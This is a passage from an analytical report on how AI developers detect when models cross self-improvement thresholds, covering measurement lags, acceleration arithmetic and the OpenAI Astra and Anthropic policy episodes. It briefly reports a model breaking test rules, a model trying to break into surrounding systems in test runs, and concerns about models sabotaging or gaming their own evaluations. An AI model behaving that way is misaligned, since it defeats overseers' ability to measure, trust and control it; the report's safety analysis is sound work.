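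The survey also made it harder to see a trend, because it deliberately included other staff when earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Claude. Anthropic reasoned that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, though it acknowledged that less experienced users may not know what a model can do. The median respondent reported a 100% gain in productivity. Anthropic called the estimates more modest than in previous surveys, but because the respondents were different, this doesn't show that the gains had shrunk.

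If Anthropic had been wrong, the mistake would have had little effect, because the ASL-3 security standard already applied to Opus 4.6 and Anthropic had prepared the sabotage report. A mistake about AI R&D-5, the threshold for dramatic acceleration, would have been more serious, since Anthropic had only preliminary measurements and no detailed safeguards for that level.

### Measuring the pace of progress

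OpenAI's lagging test for its Critical level is progress at five times the earlier pace for several months. Applying it requires comparing generations of models, but OpenAI doesn't explain how to tell whether two generations represent equal steps, or how many months count as "several".

The ordinary pace of algorithmic progress is also uncertain. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has estimated how long better algorithms take to double what developers get from a given amount of computation in a model's main training run. Its 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months.

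Suppose researchers found that this efficiency was now doubling every 4.5 months. Progress would be more than three times as fast as before if the old doubling time was 14.3 months, but no faster if it was 4.5 months. Even if efficiency were now doubling every two months, progress could have sped up by a factor of anywhere from about 2 to about 7, so OpenAI couldn't say with confidence whether it had reached the fivefold mark.

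This probably makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because a method that overstates the old pace may also overstate the new one, which would cancel part of the error. But an estimate of the new pace has to rely on a few months of data and a few models, which adds other errors.

Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling, which is harder to see than a larger change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) summarises how the company monitors whether its models' improvement is accelerating. METR also received results on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

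On a scale like this, a doubled pace makes the line twice as steep. But a company that finishes a major model every two months adds only three points in half a year, and a single unusually good model could make the line look steeper. Waiting for more models would show whether the pace had doubled, but it would also lengthen the detection lag.

The unassisted baseline is getting harder to observe too. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic therefore has no recent period that shows how fast it would advance without AI. It has to estimate that from older data, or from what staff think they could have done without AI.

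A forecast, such as the one Anthropic relied on in November 2026, can allow a company to conclude months earlier that a threshold has been crossed. But it depends more on the company's judgement, because reasonable people can disagree more easily about a forecast than about a measurement.

A company that tested only for full automation wouldn't need to measure the pace of progress, but it could miss a large acceleration. METR criticised the February report on this ground. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction, progress could speed up massively without crossing a threshold for full automation. The doubling threshold in Anthropic's current policy covers this case, provided the company can detect the doubling.

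### Using the model before the evaluation is finished

A company has to make some internal use of a model before it can finish evaluating the model's AI R&D abilities. Anthropic's staff needed to work with Opus 4.6 before they could say whether it might replace a researcher, and some of the best evidence that a model can do research comes from using it on research tasks.

Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 during training, which should shorten the delay between a model crossing a threshold and someone noticing. But it used the model extensively to debug the software that ran the evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the measurement of its own abilities in this way, and that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It didn't consider this a significant risk for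 Opus 4.6, because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals.

Claude's help was also useful. An automated comparison of results showed that Opus 4.6 had repeatedly broken the rules in parts of the kernel test, a fault that people had found in Opus 4.5 by reading transcripts. Companies will probably need this sort of help if evaluations have to keep up with faster development, even though it makes the results depend more on the models.

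Outsiders see less than company staff do. Chan and colleagues warn that AI R&D could be substantially automated without outsiders seeing it, because companies use the relevant systems internally first. They add that mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover this use or don't specify what companies must report. Most of what the public knows comes from figures the companies choose to publish.

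One of these is Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", with people supervising only at a high level. According to Anthropic, the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Even so, a company that checked only twice a year could have found its AI leading almost none of its research at one check and about a quarter at the next.

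The index is a better measure of automation than of acceleration. Claude could lead a quarter of the work but speed up progress only slightly if that quarter consisted of easy tasks or if everyone was waiting for chips. It could also lead very little of the work but speed up progress a lot by helping people choose better experiments. A jump in the index is therefore a good reason to measure the pace of progress directly.

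OpenAI's announcements in autumn 2026 show how hard it is for outsiders to tell when a threshold was crossed. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Three days later, it said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI evidently didn't treat GPT-6 Astra as having reached its High threshold for self-improvement, because the first model it released at that level was GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17.

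Ten weeks passed between the claim about the intern and the first release of a model at High. This could be a detection lag, because a system that does several days of skilled work sounds fairly close to the mid-career research engineer in OpenAI's definition of High.

Ordinary progress could also explain the ten weeks. When OpenAI announced the intern, people still had to intervene in over half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people could complete in hours or days. An outsider can't easily choose between the two explanations, because the High level has no numerical test. OpenAI might also have recognised internally, well before November, that a model had reached High.

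### Who decides that a model has crossed?

One internal team tested Opus 4.6's AI R&D abilities and another criticised the findings. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive then made the decision. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who decide know the most about their models, but they also have to meet release dates and keep up with competitors.

Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the barriers to good testing. A company may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and then focus on justifying the dismissal, especially when a deadline is close. A test could then detect the ability promptly, and the company would still treat the model as safer than it is. Anthropic's follow-up with the five dissenting staff could look like motivated reasoning to an outsider. METR saw only summaries of those conversations, but had no reason to think Anthropic had put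 strong pressure on anyone.

Outside evaluators could help, but they have paid less attention to self-improvement than to other dangers. According to one critic, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement, the third category OpenAI tracks. That may change, since OpenAI and Anthropic both pledged in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in their companies.

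METR's review of Anthropic's February report is an outside check on claims about automated research, and it shows how long such a check can take. METR officially began on March 6, about a month after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and sent Anthropic its completed review on April 27. By then Anthropic had assessed the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which the review explicitly doesn't cover. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR wants companies in future to be able to redact sensitive material but not to veto publication.

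METR asked for evidence that would give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms over time and its spending on the inputs to AI R&D. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports to officials and independent auditors. These could cover the share of research contributions that AI systems make, how quickly algorithms improve, and incidents involving internal AI systems. They also want to know how companies divide their research budgets between people, computation for experiments and computation for running AI workers, so that they can estimate whether automated research would speed up or fade.

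The budget figures would also be useful for detection. Companies keep accounts anyway, and these don't depend on how survey questions are worded. A company that moved much of its research budget from salaries to AI labour would show how useful it thinks AI labour is, whatever its staff say. The figures would still be weak evidence about sabotage or the actual pace of progress, so a government would need other measures too.

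### Are developers likely to be caught off guard?

Clymer and colleagues think that growing automation "is unlikely to catch developers off guard". A company can measure how much code its agents write, test whether they can do tasks that take people weeks, and ask staff how useful the agents are. It has commercial reasons to do all this, because it needs to know whether its product works.

The record so far mostly suggests that someone would notice in time. Anthropic said that the AI R&D-4 threshold was getting hard to rule out before it judged that any model had crossed it. It also published figures on the share of code written by AI while that share was still rising. Staff who hand most of their programming to AI would almost certainly notice that their work has changed.

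The indicators that Clymer and colleagues suggest are becoming less informative. Once AI writes over 80% of the code, that share can rise by less than 20 percentage points, even if AI's effect on research grows tenfold. METR doesn't trust its measurements for tasks that take people weeks. Companies can still ask their staff, but Anthropic's survey showed that the results depend heavily on how the question is worded and on what happens to people who give an unexpected answer.

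Their optimism also applies only to gradual automation. They propose no specific metric for their other threshold, at which AI agents could rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities. They think developers could see progress level off but might not know whether a gradual change in the trend would last, and that forecasting more than a year ahead may be difficult. They also warn that rapid advances inside AI developers could surprise governments. When they wrote in 2025, the American and British AI testing institutes assessed models only before external release.

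A company can also notice that AI is transforming its research without knowing whether it has crossed a particular threshold. It may know within weeks that a new model is far more useful, then take months to decide whether the gain is equivalent to giving every researcher a mid-career engineer, or to doubling the pace of progress. Better tests would remove only part of that delay, because some of it comes from vague definitions and the company's reluctance to reach an inconvenient conclusion.

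Clymer and colleagues propose strengthening control and security measures step by step as automation increases, so that the exact date of crossing a threshold matters less. A company could review more of its agents' work each time they took on more of the research, without first agreeing that they had crossed a threshold. This approach suits monitoring and limits on computing power, which a company can tighten quickly, better than it suits a shielded data centre, which gives little protection until it is finished.

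## How much progress could pass before a threshold fires?

A company that waits for a speed-up to show in its data keeps making faster progress while it waits. OpenAI's Critical level comes closest to stating both how large the speed-up must be and how long it must last, so critics have used it to work out how much progress could pass in that time. In May 2026, the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* estimated that roughly three years' worth of progress would pass before the threshold fired.

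### The arithmetic behind the three years

The estimate concerns the lagging test, which requires five times the 2024 pace of progress for several months. The post takes "several" to mean six, and assumes that progress jumps straight to the fivefold pace and stays there. Six months at that pace gives two and a half years' worth of progress, so "roughly three years" rounds up generously. Six months' worth would have happened at the ordinary pace anyway, which leaves two years of extra progress.

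The result depends most on the undefined "several months". If that means three months instead of six, the result falls to 15 months' worth of progress. The framework's wording, "sustainably for several months", might also let OpenAI declare a crossing after one or two four-week generations if it judged that the pace would last, but OpenAI wouldn't have to declare it that early.

The post also assumes a constant pace, which is cautious because its author expects progress to go quickly from five times the ordinary pace to ten or twenty times. The table shows how many months' worth of ordinary progress would pass if the multiplier rose by the same percentage each month and reached those levels at the end of the wait. It also includes a doubled pace, the level in Anthropic's threshold.

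| Pace during the wait | Three-month wait | Six-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the ordinary pace | 6 | 12 |
| Five times | 15 | 30 |
| Rising from five to ten times | 22 | 43 |
| Rising from five to twenty times | 32 | 65 |

These figures leave out the progress made while the pace climbs to fivefold. If the pace rose steadily from ordinary to fivefold over a year, that year would add about 30 months' worth of progress. Six more months at a constant fivefold pace would bring the total to five years' worth in 18 months. A company that noticed the climb could start on its safeguards during it, and OpenAI has promised to start once a model appears likely to cross the threshold. But the company would need another way to notice, because the lagging test wouldn't fire until the end of the 18 months.

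Time horizons, the length of tasks AI systems can complete, make these amounts easier to picture. Chan and colleagues report that they have doubled about every three months since 2024. At five times that pace, they would double roughly every 18 days. A 16-hour horizon would then grow to about three months of full-time human work during a three-month wait, and to about eight years during a six-month one. At twice the pace, it would grow to about six weeks of work in six months. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI hasn't said that it would apply its test to time horizons.

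Anthropic's threshold compares well here because less progress happens during a given wait at a doubled pace than at a faster one, and because Anthropic can act on a forecast without waiting.

### Would the acceleration feed itself?

So far the multiplier has been an assumption. Whether it would keep rising depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI systems add to the research workforce, which speeds up the next improvement, but researchers also use up the easy ideas, which slows it down.

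Chan and colleagues give an equation for this contest in the supplement to their paper:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it is improving, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra labour speeds up research, and β (beta) determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The equation leaves out limits on computing power and data.

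Suppose AI does all of the research, and that its software then becomes twice as good.

1. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so when A doubles, E doubles too.
2. The doubled workforce multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ.
3. The remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β.
4. Overall, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β).

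If λ and β are equal, the two effects cancel and progress continues at a steady rate. If λ is larger, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if β is larger, each takes more. Researchers call λ divided by β the returns to research effort, or r, so r = 1 is the boundary between progress that speeds up and progress that slows down. For example, with λ at 0.5 and β at 1, r is 0.5 and each doubling takes about 41% longer than the one before.

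The first step is the weakest. It works well when "better" means cheaper to run, because halving the cost of an AI researcher lets a company run two for the same money. When "better" means more capable, the company gets better researchers rather than more of them, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume the same proportion holds for capability, and call the assumption potentially questionable.

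### The estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all high enough for progress to accelerate. But the 90% intervals are about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of the three subfields the data are also compatible with progress that fades.

Chan and colleagues then calculate how quickly progress would accelerate under the central estimates. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements double training efficiency. The second would take about three and a half months, and the ninth about two weeks. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times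 as fast as at the start.

On the same figures, progress would reach double its starting pace after about nine and a half months and five times that pace after about 15. By then, about 27 months' worth of ordinary progress would have happened. The pace would double again in the next two months, so it would never stay near fivefold for several months. If OpenAI waited three months after the pace reached fivefold, more than two further years' worth of ordinary progress would happen. The equation can't be used for a six-month wait, because its curve goes to infinity about four months after the pace reaches fivefold.

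Anthropic's threshold would do better in this scenario, but it would still leave too little time. The pace of progress would go from double to tenfold in about seven and a half months. Even a company that declared the crossing the day it happened couldn't finish a two-year safeguard in that time unless it had started long before or AI greatly shortened the work.

The 17-month estimate depends heavily on the length of the first doubling. If that doubling took 14.3 months, the upper end of Epoch AI's interval, instead of 4.5, reaching the tenfold pace would take about four and a half years, which is long enough to build many safeguards. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, and a company that had just automated all of its research would probably also get an immediate boost, which would shorten the time.

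The average λ of 1.40 is also surprising, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the economic theory behind such equations sets λ at 1 or less, because researchers duplicate each other's work and take time to coordinate. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would fall just below 1 and progress would very slowly fade. But λ and β come from the same data, so a lower λ would probably go with a lower β. If r stayed at 1.39 with λ at 1, progress would still reach the tenfold pace, after about 23 months.

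Chan and colleagues give further reasons to doubt the estimates, which come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. Some software improvements work well only in very large models, so researchers may have credited software with gains that depended on more chips, which would make r look too high. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting authors on published papers, which could make the estimate too high or too low.

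Other omissions would make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run. They also treat researchers as interchangeable, although even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If AI systems become more talented researchers, the effective workforce could grow faster than the head count.

### What could hold the feedback back?

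Even an r well above 1 doesn't guarantee acceleration, because the equation leaves out several things that research needs. The most important is probably computing power for experiments, which a million automated researchers would have to share. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments.

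Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied whether this would stop an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data suggest it would, if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Suppose an experiment is useful only if it uses at least 1% of the computing of a full run. When the full run grows tenfold, each experiment needs ten times as much computing, so a company with the same chips can run only a tenth as many. Better algorithms don't solve this, because they make the full run and the experiments more efficient by the same proportion.

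Experiments may not have to grow this way. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and more research might improve those predictions. AI systems might also choose more informative experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well extra labour can substitute for computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

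Computing power could also limit what a company gains from the ideas it finds. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for the main training run improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best new ideas help only in ever larger models, a company with a fixed number of chips will eventually gain little from finding more such ideas. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the gap could instead arise because researchers expected to build large models and so found methods suited to them. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for different methods.

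Suppose AI does 80% of the work on each research project instantly, and people need as long as before for the remaining 20%. Research then goes five times as fast, and better AI can't speed it up further unless it takes over some of the human part. Doubling the pace would only require AI to cut the time per project in half. Tasks that AI can't automate are therefore a much bigger obstacle to the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's threshold than to the doubling in Anthropic's.

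*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) found that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, where the model's growth becomes infinite. A company that starts building state-level security at the beginning of that period may have enough time to finish. But most of the acceleration in such models comes near the end, and as Chan and colleagues note, nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate.

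AI may also speed up only some parts of its own development. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI cuts one of them to a hundredth of that. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so efficiency almost doubles, but further work on the improved process can save at most another 0.5 units. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Some processes also have natural limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

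A company might see its pace of progress double for six months, declare a threshold crossed, and then see progress slow again. Or it might dismiss the start of a lasting acceleration as a temporary spurt.

A large training run can take three months or more, but OpenAI's example of a fivefold pace is a new model generation every four weeks. To keep up that pace, a company would have to shorten its runs, overlap them, or repeatedly improve the same model after its main training. Chan and colleagues think these workarounds are plausible but say it is unclear how far they can go.

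Adding researchers can't always shorten a project, either, because some problems have to be solved in sequence. A thousand researchers waiting for the same result finish no sooner than ten. Chan and colleagues, citing work by the economist Philip Trammell, warn that the usual equations may not hold for extremely large amounts of labour. Economists have checked them against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

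Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. AI research can get around this more easily than most fields, because an AI agent can change code, run it and learn from the result. Biology often has to wait for slow, expensive experiments. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automated AI research won't quickly produce superintelligence in every domain, because systems need slow, expensive experience of the real world to get good at most things.

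If Reed is right, progress could speed up sharply in programming and AI research and only slightly elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It might not trigger Anthropic's threshold, which measures AI capabilities as a whole. A model could become far better at AI research, and so more valuable to steal and better placed to sabotage its successors, while the overall pace of progress stayed below double.

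### How short can each round of improvement get?

Ord's paper concerns another limit, the time between one AI system and the improved system it helps to build, which he calls the generation time. Real improvements arrive in steps, some of which take months, but most models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous.

In a continuous model, an r even slightly above 1 sends capabilities to infinity by a definite date. Ord shows that this can't happen, however large the steps become, if each step takes some minimum time, because only finitely many steps fit before any date. For capabilities to become infinite, the steps would have to get shorter without limit. If the first took two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, infinitely many would fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could shorten the whole cycle like this, because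 training takes time and new chips take even longer.

He finds it plausible instead that progress starts at its human pace and speeds up as AI shortens the cycle. Once the cycle can't get any shorter, progress would settle at a much faster but steady rate, and it would eventually level off as AI approaches some limit.

This result does little to defend the thresholds, because they can fail without infinite growth if enough progress happens while the safeguards are being built. Ord points out that if AI made progress only ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of ordinary progress. A safeguard that takes two years to build would then arrive after twenty years' worth of progress. A threshold's usefulness depends on how fast the steady rate is and how long progress takes to reach it, and Ord's mathematics doesn't settle either.

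He also shows that a company can't confirm or rule out an explosion from its own recent data unless researchers know the form of the underlying relationship. Suppose capabilities grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. That looks like the start of an explosion, but it fits many futures, including ones in which growth soon levels off. This makes part of Anthropic's threshold hard to apply, because the company must judge whether the trend would bring even greater acceleration if it continued.

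### Where the feedback stood in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure the loop. They asked when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

They estimate that the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Historically, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling efficiency has taken a doubling of research effort. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Those 4.5 points would then have to double research effort in turn, which works out to about 15% per point.

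They then estimated the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. At this rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half, and progress would gradually slow unless the company added people or chips.

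The true gain per point may well be lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Making people faster at their tasks also speeds up research by less, because research needs computing power too. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If productivity had hardly changed over the first eight points and then quadrupled over the last eight, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, above the bar. Cunningham and colleagues say the gain has been increasing, though they can't say how fast.

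The bar is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold for the whole process of building a model. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the bar would fall to between 7% and 8%, and the 9% estimate would already exceed it. But if research inputs are now growing faster than they assumed, the bar is higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

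The loop probably wasn't sustaining itself yet, though it seems nobody could say how far short it fell. Two members of the team wrote in a METR (2026) note that their calibration was "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They didn't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues conclude from the same work that newer systems are probably approaching the required level.

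Other evidence suggests a stronger loop but doesn't show that overall progress has sped up. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the quick succession of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview might be the start of an acceleration, driven by Anthropic, but that it was too early to tell.

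Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. Time horizons used to double about every seven months and now double about every three, so by that measure the pace of progress has already more than doubled. But the change began in 2024, and AI wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code as late as January 2025, so automated research can't explain much of the speedup. Anthropic therefore has good reason to require that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of any doubling of the pace.

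Forecasters have treated a large acceleration as a serious possibility, but an unlikely one. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. They answered before AI wrote most of the code at Anthropic, so they might give higher numbers now.

### Which thresholds does this damage most?

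Acceleration affects the lagging test for OpenAI's Critical level most, because that test requires the largest speed-up and then a wait of several months, during which progress is at its fastest. Google DeepMind's acceleration level also requires the speed-up to happen first, but DeepMind could declare it much earlier because it hasn't said how large the speed-up must be. Acceleration affects Anthropic's threshold less, provided the company is willing to act on forecasts. It hardly affects OpenAI's High level, because a model can reach that level while progress is still near its ordinary pace.

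The Critical level's lagging test would also miss a moderate acceleration. If progress settled at four times the 2024 pace, two years would bring eight years' worth of progress and the test would never fire. Bottlenecks that reduce the chance of an explosion also make this outcome more likely. OpenAI would then have to rely on the leading indicator, a superhuman research-scientist agent, to recognize that a model had reached the Critical level.

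A slow acceleration would help companies that use the time. If the pace of progress took five years to double, a company could watch the change happen, improve its measurements and finish a safeguard that takes two years to build well before the doubling was complete. It would still have to start building the safeguard before the threshold fired.

If AI progress never accelerated, the critics' most alarming estimates would not apply, but a company that adopted safeguards late would still be exposed to theft and sabotage.

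## How have developers answered the criticism?

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly answered the criticism indirectly, in announcements about particular models and explanations of policy changes. In two of their answers, they dispute the claim that thresholds trigger too late, saying that a company can act while it is still unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold and can stop training when its safeguards aren't good enough. Two other answers would matter even if every threshold triggered too late. Anthropic has moved from strict triggers to regular reports and achievable goals, and both companies point to the downsides of holding back while rivals carry on.

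### Acting before a crossing is certain

OpenAI's conduct suggests that a company can act before it has proof that a model has crossed a threshold. In the critics' worst cases, the company does nothing until it has that proof. The best example of acting sooner is Astra, the first model OpenAI has placed at a Critical level.

In early August 2026, OpenAI's tests of its then-unreleased model Astra showed large advances in coding and hacking. On August 6, the company concluded that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) made this public the next day. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

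OpenAI had not yet established that Astra could do either, but it still paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, strengthened the protection of the weights, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework requires. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

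Further tests led OpenAI to designate Astra Critical on September 1, 25 days after the warning. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI began releasing the model on September 3, at first limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

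The precautions began within a day of the first serious doubt, more than three weeks before the company was sure.

The safeguards are less reassuring, because OpenAI wrote them while it already had the model. Its 2025 framework had left the Critical standard unspecified. The company listed some stricter controls on August 7 and described more on August 18. On September 1 it said safeguards at this level must stop malicious users from developing serious attacks and quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. In the same post, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, so outsiders first saw the standard when OpenAI said Astra had met it.

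OpenAI describes its framework as a guide for "planning what our company would do as those capabilities emerge". This fairly describes what happened in August 2026, and planning to act as capabilities emerge is close to what the critics object to.

It is also unclear whether the framework's halt clause ever took effect. OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra, but some training and evaluation continued under the new rules. On August 28, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical, it restarted a large training run it had held back. Outsiders can't tell whether this complied with the framework. It may have, since OpenAI hadn't yet made the finding and may already have settled the standard internally.

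### Would the same precaution work for AI research?

A company that acts as a precaution can start work on safeguards while it is still unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold. For Astra, this allowed work to start 25 days earlier. That was enough because engineers can add filters, isolated networks and monitors in weeks, and OpenAI had already been hardening its research systems since the Hugging Face attack in July. For a safeguard that takes two years, starting 25 days early shortens the wait by about 3%. To avoid the wait entirely, a company would have to be unable to rule out the crossing for two years beforehand and work on the safeguard throughout that time.

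Doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold can last longer than it did with Astra. Anthropic already found it hard to rule out that Opus 4.5 had reached its entry-level researcher threshold. It promised sabotage reports at that point, and so took on the main alignment work without waiting for the threshold to be crossed. This directly answers the criticism that thresholds trigger too late, but only for a document, which a company can write far sooner than it can build a shielded data centre.

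Doubt about a model's abilities is also easier to act on in cybersecurity, where testers can check whether an attack on a browser works. OpenAI has no comparable test for a superhuman research scientist. It might notice late that a model could be one, or be unable to rule it out for so long that staff stop acting on the doubt.

OpenAI's framework is meant to give earlier warning through its High level, which should prompt preparation for Critical. Cybersecurity is the first category where the length of that warning can be checked. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, about six months before it could no longer rule out Critical. If self-improvement followed the same course, OpenAI would become unable to rule out Critical in about May 2027, six months after it released GPT-6.2 Astra at High in November 2026. One case is weak evidence for a forecast,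 and hacking ability may improve at a different rate from research ability.

Whatever the rate, six months is plenty of time to write a standard, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one for Critical cybersecurity in that time. This supports the critics' premise that companies leave much of the work until a model reaches a threshold. A private draft may have existed, but nobody outside the company could have checked whether it was good enough.

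Part of the Astra work, the safeguards against a model acting on its own, would also be useful with an automated AI researcher. OpenAI says this danger applies to internal development as well as to release. One test used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried.

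That is a large improvement if the result carries over to real use. But OpenAI designed the test and ran it in a simulated environment, and a model that recognised the trap would also have scored zero.

### Reports and goals in place of triggers

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped the rule that the company must have certain safeguards or stop once a model crosses a threshold. It relies instead on Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals. The reports don't depend on a threshold being crossed, so a lag in detecting a crossing can't delay them, and they cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. But reporting that a safeguard is missing doesn't put it in place, so this reply is relevant to the criticism that thresholds trigger too late but doesn't answer it.

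The fullest defence of the change is Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky helped METR develop the first policies of this kind in 2023 and led Anthropic's rewrite, though he wrote the post in his own name.

Karnofsky accepts much of the critics' argument. In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that models would cross the upper AI R&D threshold within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state attackers by that point. Karnofsky saw no "plausible path" to that protection in time unless Anthropic paused, potentially for years, or prioritized security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He concludes that the company shouldn't have been committed to stopping, whereas critics conclude that it should have started earlier or should be ready to stop.

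One of Karnofsky's reasons is that the commitment to protect against states had stopped motivating people. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard had asked for protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. This was hard but possible, and it got many departments to work together on something they would otherwise have neglected. To protect against states, however, staff could either gamble on long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement didn't take effect soon. Karnofsky thinks the best goals are ambitious but achievable, just as a runner gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for a world record.

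Karnofsky also says that under the old rules he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", because Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it had declared that a model had crossed the upper threshold. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he no longer wanted it to face that pressure.

This second reason does concern timing. If declaring a threshold met brings heavy obligations, a company will be tempted to delay, so a strict threshold may be declared met later than a lenient one. Events under version 3 fit this. In August 2026, Anthropic gave a higher estimate of misalignment risk than its own argument supported, and in November it declared its acceleration threshold met based on a forecast. It might well have been slower under the 2025 rules, which would have required at least ASL-4 security or a halt.

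### Has a late trigger become a weaker one?

Critics could reply that it was easy for Anthropic to declare a crossing early because so little depended on it. No specific level of security became mandatory in November, and the company kept full discretion over whether to stop.

The first reply below Karnofsky's post calls the change a broken promise. The commenter writes that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that some also said Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't keep out state-backed hackers. The commenter, who has an amateur background in computer security, had told people that this level of protection was out of reach and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. Employees dismissed the prediction, but Anthropic did change the requirement first.

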